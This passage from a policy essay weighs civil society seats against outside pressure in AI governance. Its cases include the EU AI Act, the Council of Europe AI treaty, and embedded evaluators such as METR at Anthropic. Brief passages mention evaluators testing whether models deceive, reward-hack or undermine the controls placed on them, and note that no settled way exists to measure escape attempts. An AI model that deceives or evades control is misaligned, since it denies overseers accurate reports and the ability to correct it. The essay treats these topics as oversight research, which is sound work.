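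Campaigners lost in Colorado, which had passed a broad AI law in 2024 to protect people from discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued to stop it. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the law with a weaker one based mainly on giving people notice, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that the new version had lost "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported. The lawsuits may only have sped up the change, because Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it and the legislature had already delayed it once. Still, companies and governments can use the courts as easily as campaigners can, and they usually have more money for lawyers.

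Industry pressure doesn't always work either. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in the same month the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, and he signed it anyway. This isn't evidence that civil society persuaded him.

### The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty

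Rights groups have had some of their clearest effects on the wording of the EU's AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal banned only four kinds of AI, including social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by the police. It did not require organisations that use high-risk AI to assess its effects on people's rights. In November 2021 more than 100 organisations jointly asked for that requirement and more bans. They had no place in the negotiations, so they lobbied the European Parliament, which had to approve the law.

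Parliament adopted both ideas in June 2023, and parts of them remained in the Act after final negotiations with governments. Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private ones such as lenders and insurers, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems. Article 5 now also bans building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately, and bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons.

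The groups failed to win some of their most important demands. Parliament had voted for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, but the final Act lets police use it to search for kidnap victims or suspects in serious crimes, among other purposes. The ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover policing or border control.

The EU's data protection authorities had also called for several of the bans in June 2021. A scandal in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, had shown the harm that automated fraud detection can do. Civil society probably had more influence on the rights assessment than on the bans, because few companies or governments wanted the assessment.

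Many of the same groups did worse with the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the EU, when it was negotiating a treaty on AI. At first, accredited groups could observe the drafting. In early 2023, reportedly at the request of the United States, the negotiators moved the drafting to a group open only to governments. After that, observers could only attend plenary sessions and submit written comments.

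The draft published around that time covered both public authorities and companies. The treaty governments adopted in May 2024 fully covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each country must address the risks but can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Dozens of organisations had publicly urged the negotiators not to treat companies differently from public authorities.

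Exclusion from the drafting group probably wasn't the main reason for this defeat. The United States didn't want a treaty that bound its companies, and other governments wanted the United States to sign. Observers in the room couldn't have changed those positions, but they could have learned earlier that a compromise was forming and which governments might still resist it.

### Does outside pressure do more than a seat?

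| Decision | Who had the power | Civil society's route | Result for civil society | Other forces at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring | Two attorneys general | Petitions and open letters | Partial success | Officials' own priorities; Musk's lawsuit |
| Federal ban on state laws | US Senate | Legal analysis, letters and lobbying | Success, though the White House tried other routes | Republican governors, state attorneys general and populists |
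| SB 53 | California's legislature and governor | Sponsoring the bill | Partial success, without audits | Academics' advice; Anthropic's support |
| Colorado's AI law | State legislature and governor | Public defence of the original law | Failure | Lawsuits; the governor's doubts |
| EU AI Act | Parliament and governments | Joint statements and lobbying | Partial success | Data protection authorities; the Dutch scandal |
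| Council of Europe treaty | Governments | Observer status, comments and open letters | Failure on companies | American opposition |

The argument for outside pressure is that groups can draw on the legal power of officials. An attorney general can block a restructuring and a senator can help remove a clause, while a member of an advisory body can only advise. The sale of the .org registry followed the same pattern. Groups came closest to having a seat during the Council of Europe's negotiations, but governments moved the substantive negotiating elsewhere.

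In 2025, OpenAI gave civil society a limited role by appointing a commission of civic leaders to advise on its charitable work in areas such as health and education. That work is worthwhile, but the attorneys general, not the commission, negotiated over who could stop a dangerous model.

These cases are biased in favour of outside pressure, though. Legislatures and attorneys general made most of the decisions, and civil society doesn't have seats there, so seats couldn't have influenced those decisions. Public campaigns also leave letters and news stories behind, whereas hardly anyone outside a standards committee will know if a member quietly gets a bad paragraph removed.

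Defenders of seats can fairly reply that campaigners can't fight a decision they haven't heard about. In each successful case, campaigners could read the proposal in time to respond. OpenAI announced its plan, Congress and the European Parliament publish bills and amendments, and LawAI could analyse Blackburn's compromise only because it had the text. If a testing institute drops a test for dangerous medical advice, it may do so without a bill, an announcement or a vote. Members with a right to see the test plan would be best placed to raise the alarm.

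This argument is stronger for AI safety institutions than for legislatures, but it depends on what members may do with the information. A member who needs permission to speak publicly, as NIST AI Consortium members do when they discuss its work, can't warn anyone outside in time. Civil society groups can also get information without a seat. The coalition's request to reopen the OpenAI deal relied on evidence from Musk's lawsuit, although a lawsuit may reveal documents only years after the decision. Leaks, whistleblowers and laws that require publication can also provide information.

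Whether a seat stops a group from campaigning depends mainly on the seat's terms. Observers at the Council of Europe could criticise the draft treaty in public while still attending its plenary sessions. EyesOnOpenAI wasn't a party to the settlement with OpenAI, so it was free to attack it about six months later. Even without a formal rule, a group that helps to write a compromise usually has to defend it, though this can be worthwhile. The sponsors of SB 53 had worked on the bill for months, so they could hardly ask Newsom to veto it when legislators removed the audits.

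Groups can avoid the problem by dividing the work, with one organisation taking the seat and another campaigning, but this requires more coordination than they usually manage. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared four open letters on AI oversight published between July and October 2026. One had 1,386 signatories from leading AI companies, and another had 84, mostly academics, civil society groups and technical experts from the Global South. All four called for independent oversight, but the organisers had worked separately, few people signed more than one, and the letters had different priorities. The coalition against the ban on state laws had an easier task because its members only had to agree on deleting a clause, not on what a new rule should contain.

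A disaster can change a company's decisions faster than civil society seats or campaigns. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account months earlier after its systems flagged the account, but it hadn't told the police. Under pressure from the Canadian government, the company promised to change its rules for reporting users, according to CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026). The promise is voluntary, Canada still has no binding AI law, and 38 lawsuits over the case are pending in an American court.

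Civil society groups want legislation, but they will have to decide what it should require. A broad duty to report users could send innocent people's private conversations to the police. After an accident, politicians have little time to work through such problems, so a group that has already drafted a workable rule has a better chance of getting it adopted.

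## Which AI safety decisions would a seat improve?

A civil society seat would probably help most when an AI safety body chooses what to test, sets a limit on risk or decides what a standard should cover. These choices depend partly on values, and the body usually has months to make them. Running a test requires specialists. In the first hours after an accident, outside specialists and civil society members can't add much.

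| Function | Knowledge in short supply | Secrecy needed | Speed needed | Fact or values | Who could add most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | How people use and misuse models | Moderate | Low | Both | Civil society, with expert help |
| Running tests | How to get a model to show what it can do | High | High | Mostly fact | Independent experts |
| Setting acceptable risk | What people would give up for more safety | Low | Low | Mostly values | Civil society or randomly chosen citizens |
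| Advising on release | How the results compare with the limit | High | High | Mostly fact, if the limit is clear | Neither |
| Reporting incidents | What happened to users | High at first | High at first | Both | Neither at first; civil society on the rules |
| Writing standards | What the draft leaves out | Low | Low | Both | Civil society on scope; experts on methods |

### Choosing what to test

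Each test an institute adds takes staff time from another. Its engineers know which tests are possible, but they probably don't hear from debt advisers whose clients lost their homes after following a chatbot's advice. Choosing between a test of financial advice and one more test of hacking also means deciding whose losses matter more.

Test questions need to stay secret because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. This problem is manageable, since outside members can discuss the subject of a test without seeing the questions.

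A seat with some control over the test plan would give the debt advisers' problem a place in the plan even if the staff preferred something else. If the institute only phoned the advisers, the staff could decide that the problem wasn't important. A sceptic would say that a phone call is enough, and the environmental studies support this view, since new information from participants did little by itself to improve decisions.

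For example, an institute that runs 40 tests a year could let its outside members choose four. After two years, it could compare how often those eight tests and the tests its staff chose found a serious fault. The sample would be small, but it would be better evidence than AI institutes have now.

### Running the tests

Even experts find it difficult to test an AI model well. At a conference in October 2026, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that testers who examine only a model can miss the effect of its harness, the software that lets it act as an agent. A better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

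The timing of outside tests also matters. Outside testers used to get a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the fault behind the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, an evaluator, had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to work inside AI companies, but a test of the finished model can't prevent an accident that happens during training.

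A consumer group would add little to this work unless it employed such specialists, and it would also need to keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A consumer group could adopt similar rules if somebody paid for them, but its representative then couldn't ask colleagues or members for advice about the test results.

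The best argument against leaving tests to experts is that the experts have no agreed method for some of the worst risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Expert opinion therefore includes a lot of personal judgement. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that others can check that judgement. Publishing it would do more to correct a technical mistake than putting a non-specialist in the laboratory.

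### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. They have kept that promise to different degrees.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had company equipment, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk teams. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. It thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

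METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in preset categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides what belongs in these categories. Сизов (2026) reports in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

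These terms are much better than the ones METR had before. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, though it did neither.

OpenAI's programme is more limited. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay.

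Apollo Research and Transluce have described their terms in detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on later models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly.

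| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks |
| **Access** | Similar to the company's own risk teams | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs |
| **Publication** | No company veto | Public reports, including on the limits of its work | Its own report, but no results for models that OpenAI hasn't released |
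| **What the company can redact** | Preset categories of information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI non-profit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. It will also tell the public which access requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve the staff that Transluce sends.

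In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI hadn't kept its September promise. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

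### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far that outside experts can correct a company's account of its own risks. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where it put the speed-up just below two and said a figure above two was plausible. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

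Anthropic's public wording made the acceleration look smaller and more certain than its private report did, though the wording wasn't false and the company thought its private estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

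In a separate assessment, METR studied internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was responsible for much of the increase (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's range is wide, at roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

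The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider power than it has under the October terms. METR had the right to reveal that the redactions mattered, so readers at least know how much they are missing. Mowshowitz supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena the redacted evidence.

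### Scrutiny without representation

Evaluators like METR check whether a company's statements about its models are true, but the public hasn't authorized them to decide what to do about their findings. For example, METR can estimate how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but people who fear for their jobs or safety never chose METR to decide how much acceleration they should accept.

The companies also chose the evaluators and agreed with them on which subjects to cover. Deception, loss of control and faster research are important, but a parents' group might have started with chatbots' effects on children. Transluce studies child safety in other work, but its OpenAI pilot doesn't cover it. An evaluator can do excellent work on the agreed subjects and still leave out what worries most of the public.

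In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) goes further and argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to provide even scrutiny. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Financial auditors must follow much stricter rules. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank can't expel a government examiner.

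Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, but the charge that it can't provide scrutiny looks too strong. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a different Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence. It also published its finding about faster research at an inconvenient time for Anthropic, which was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, as Chan and Huamani reported.

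A less obvious weakness is that so few organisations can do this work. METR has worked with five large developers, is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute, belongs to the NIST consortium and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. If METR overlooks a danger, several institutions could overlook it too. Civil society members could usefully ask why nobody had looked at something, but they would need other experts to find the answer.

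Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence. Public funding could reduce their reliance on donors and on companies' goodwill, but it wouldn't make them representatives of the public. Transluce accepts that its work "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight".

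### Setting the level of acceptable risk

Suppose a filter stops a chatbot from giving answers that could help someone poison another person. Each month, users ask a million questions about drugs and chemicals, and 200 of them come from people who mean harm. The filter blocks 150 of those 200, but it also blocks 5,000 honest questions. A stricter filter would block 190 of the 200, along with 30,000 honest questions.

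The stricter filter would prevent another 40 dangerous answers and turn away another 25,000 honest questions, or 625 for each dangerous answer prevented. Experts can measure these numbers, with some error, but not whether 625 is too many. A nurse who needs a quick answer about an overdose and the parent of someone who was poisoned may reasonably disagree about that.

This decision suits outside members well because the body can publish a proposed limit without revealing how to get around the filter, and it can take several months to decide. Nurses' and patients' groups could also explain what happens to people whose questions the chatbot refuses to answer.

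The main argument against letting civil society members make the decision is that an organised group may care about one kind of harm far more than the public does, and elected legislators have a better claim to decide for everyone. That claim is convincing when legislators set a limit, but they rarely go into this much detail, and when they don't, the company sets the limit itself. A safety body could let civil society members help write the options and leave the choice to a minister or legislature.

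### Releases and accidents

The body's own staff are probably best placed to advise on a particular release, which should mostly mean comparing test results with a limit the body has already set. The developer may be planning to launch within days, which would leave a civil society member little time to read the results. The results may also include instructions for misusing the model, so the member couldn't discuss them with anyone outside the body. More outside experts wouldn't help much either if independent evaluators had already done the tests properly.

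But close cases will always need judgement. If the limit is 2, staff still have to decide what to do about an estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error. A company also stands to lose most from a delay at release, so staff may feel pressure to read a doubtful result generously. This is a strong argument for involving someone independent in the decision. A reasonable compromise would be to let staff decide quickly and soon afterwards give their written reasons to a civil society member, who would have the right to object in public. Staff are less likely to stretch the evidence if they know that person will read their reasons.

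Civil society has more to offer in deciding beforehand what companies must report than in responding to an accident. The Tumbler Ridge shootings, for example, raised the question of when a company should tell the police about a user, and the answer affects everyone's privacy as well as public safety. In an accident, the first job is to stop the damage, warn people at risk and save the records, and a committee would only slow this down.

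Charities may also hear about accidents that companies miss or would prefer to keep quiet. A victim of fraud may phone a helpline without knowing that an AI agent was involved. In American aviation, pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, instead of to the agency that can take away their licences. An AI body could accept reports from charities in a similar way, without learning the client's name. Charities wouldn't need a seat to send these reports. A seat would be more useful in a yearly review of which reports led to a repair and which the body ignored.

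Some officials would worry that campaign groups might publicise an accident before anyone knew its cause. That is a good reason to keep early reports confidential for a fixed period, but not to exclude civil society from the later review.

### Writing standards

A standard for AI hiring tools might require developers to test whether a tool rejects women more often than men. Statisticians should decide how many applications the test needs, but disability groups are more likely to notice if a draft of the standard omits applicants who use screen readers. Drafts contain few secrets and take months or years to write, so neither secrecy nor speed is a good reason to exclude such groups.

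The case against a seat here is that it takes a lot of time and may achieve nothing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation used nearly all its rights at the World Wide Web Consortium and still lost the dispute over copy protection. When companies have already settled on the result, a small charity might do better to send one precise comment and spend the rest of its time lobbying for a law. A seat is more useful when a standard leaves something out by oversight and correcting it costs companies little, or when a regulator will use the finished standard to decide who complies with the law.

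### Alternatives to organised seats

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended ending the constitutional ban. The government held a referendum in 2018, and about 66 per cent of voters agreed. Such an assembly would suit the question of how much risk is acceptable, because its members have no organisation to promote and resemble the public more closely than campaigners do.

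It would be much less suitable for checking drafts every month. Ordinary citizens depend on whoever chooses their briefings, and a random sample can miss small groups. A community that makes up 1 per cent of the population has a 37 per cent chance of having no member among 99 people chosen purely at random. Organisers can correct for this, but only for the communities they think of. Governments can also ignore the result. Members of France's 150-person climate convention later gave their government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its response to their proposals.

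A public advocate is an official with a permanent staff who argues for the public before a regulator. California has one for customers of electricity, gas, water and telephone companies. The office employs engineers and economists and can demand information from the companies, but it has no vote on the prices they charge. An AI advocate could give the same continuous attention to test plans and standards, which few charities can afford. However, a single office would have to decide what the public wants, and a government that disliked its criticism could appoint a timid director. California also pays consumer groups that make a substantial contribution to a utility decision. An AI body that copied this rule would pay for useful work instead of attendance, though small groups would struggle to wait for the money.

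The easiest reform is a duty to answer advice in writing. In Britain, the law requires the government to respond to its independent climate advisers' yearly progress reports. A similar duty might have helped in the dispute over .org prices, where ICANN never explained why it had rejected the objections. A written reason gives journalists, courts and legislators something to test, even though officials can still write a long reply and change nothing. The duty would also make the EU's Advisory Forum much harder to ignore.

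These reforms work well together. An assembly could recommend a limit on risk, an advocate could check whether the standards stay within it, and the safety body could be required to explain any departure from it. But none of these reforms gives outsiders a share in the decision, and in the environmental studies, power over the decision was the factor most reliably associated with better results.

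### Three versions of an eleven-member board

Suppose criminals have found ways to trick AI agents into sending them users' money, and a board that writes safety standards for agents is deciding how quickly developers must fix such a flaw once someone reports it. The draft standard allows 90 days, but consumer groups want 21.

In the first version of the board, one consumer representative has an advisory seat. The ten voting members are five company employees, three technical experts and two officials. A proposal needs six votes, so the company employees can block anything by voting together. The consumer representative might notice that the draft doesn't require developers to warn users while working on a repair. The companies may well agree to add a warning, since it costs them little, but the deadline will almost certainly stay at 90 days.

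In the second version, civil society has three voting seats beside four company employees, two experts and two officials. Six votes still pass a proposal. The companies now need two allies to block one, and the civil society members need three to pass one. The civil society members can force a vote on a 21-day deadline and perhaps bargain for 60 days. But the companies insist that repairs take three months, and nobody else on the board can check this. An expert who isn't sure will probably hesitate to vote for a deadline that might be impossible.

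The board's voting rule matters as much as the number of seats. If a proposal needed eight votes, the four company members could again block anything, because the other seven would be one vote short. The three civil society members could block a weak standard with one ally, but they couldn't pass a stricter one without a company member's vote.

In the third version, the same three members also have money for an engineer, access to the documents other members see, and the right to publish a dissent. Their engineer reads the records of 20 past repairs. Developers finished 16 within 21 days, while the other four required retraining the model and took up to 80 days. The civil society members realise their proposal was too strict for some repairs. They suggest 21 days for most flaws, 90 for those that require retraining, and an immediate warning to users in both cases. This persuades both experts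 and one official, and the proposal gets its six votes.

If the official votes the other way, the proposal fails, but the three members can publish their reasons. They could use METR's terms at Anthropic, omitting company names and security details but telling readers that the missing records affected their conclusion. A regulator or legislator could then ask for the records. Under the second version, the same members would have lost the vote without knowing that they were mostly right.

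The extra rights could still fail. If the standard is voluntary, a developer can ignore even a good decision by the board. Companies might also stop sending detailed repair records once they know that a consumer group's engineer will read them. The board could discourage companies from withholding records by refusing to consider any claim about cost or timing unless every voting member has seen the evidence for it. A company that wanted 90 days would then have to show its records or make its case without citing cost or timing.
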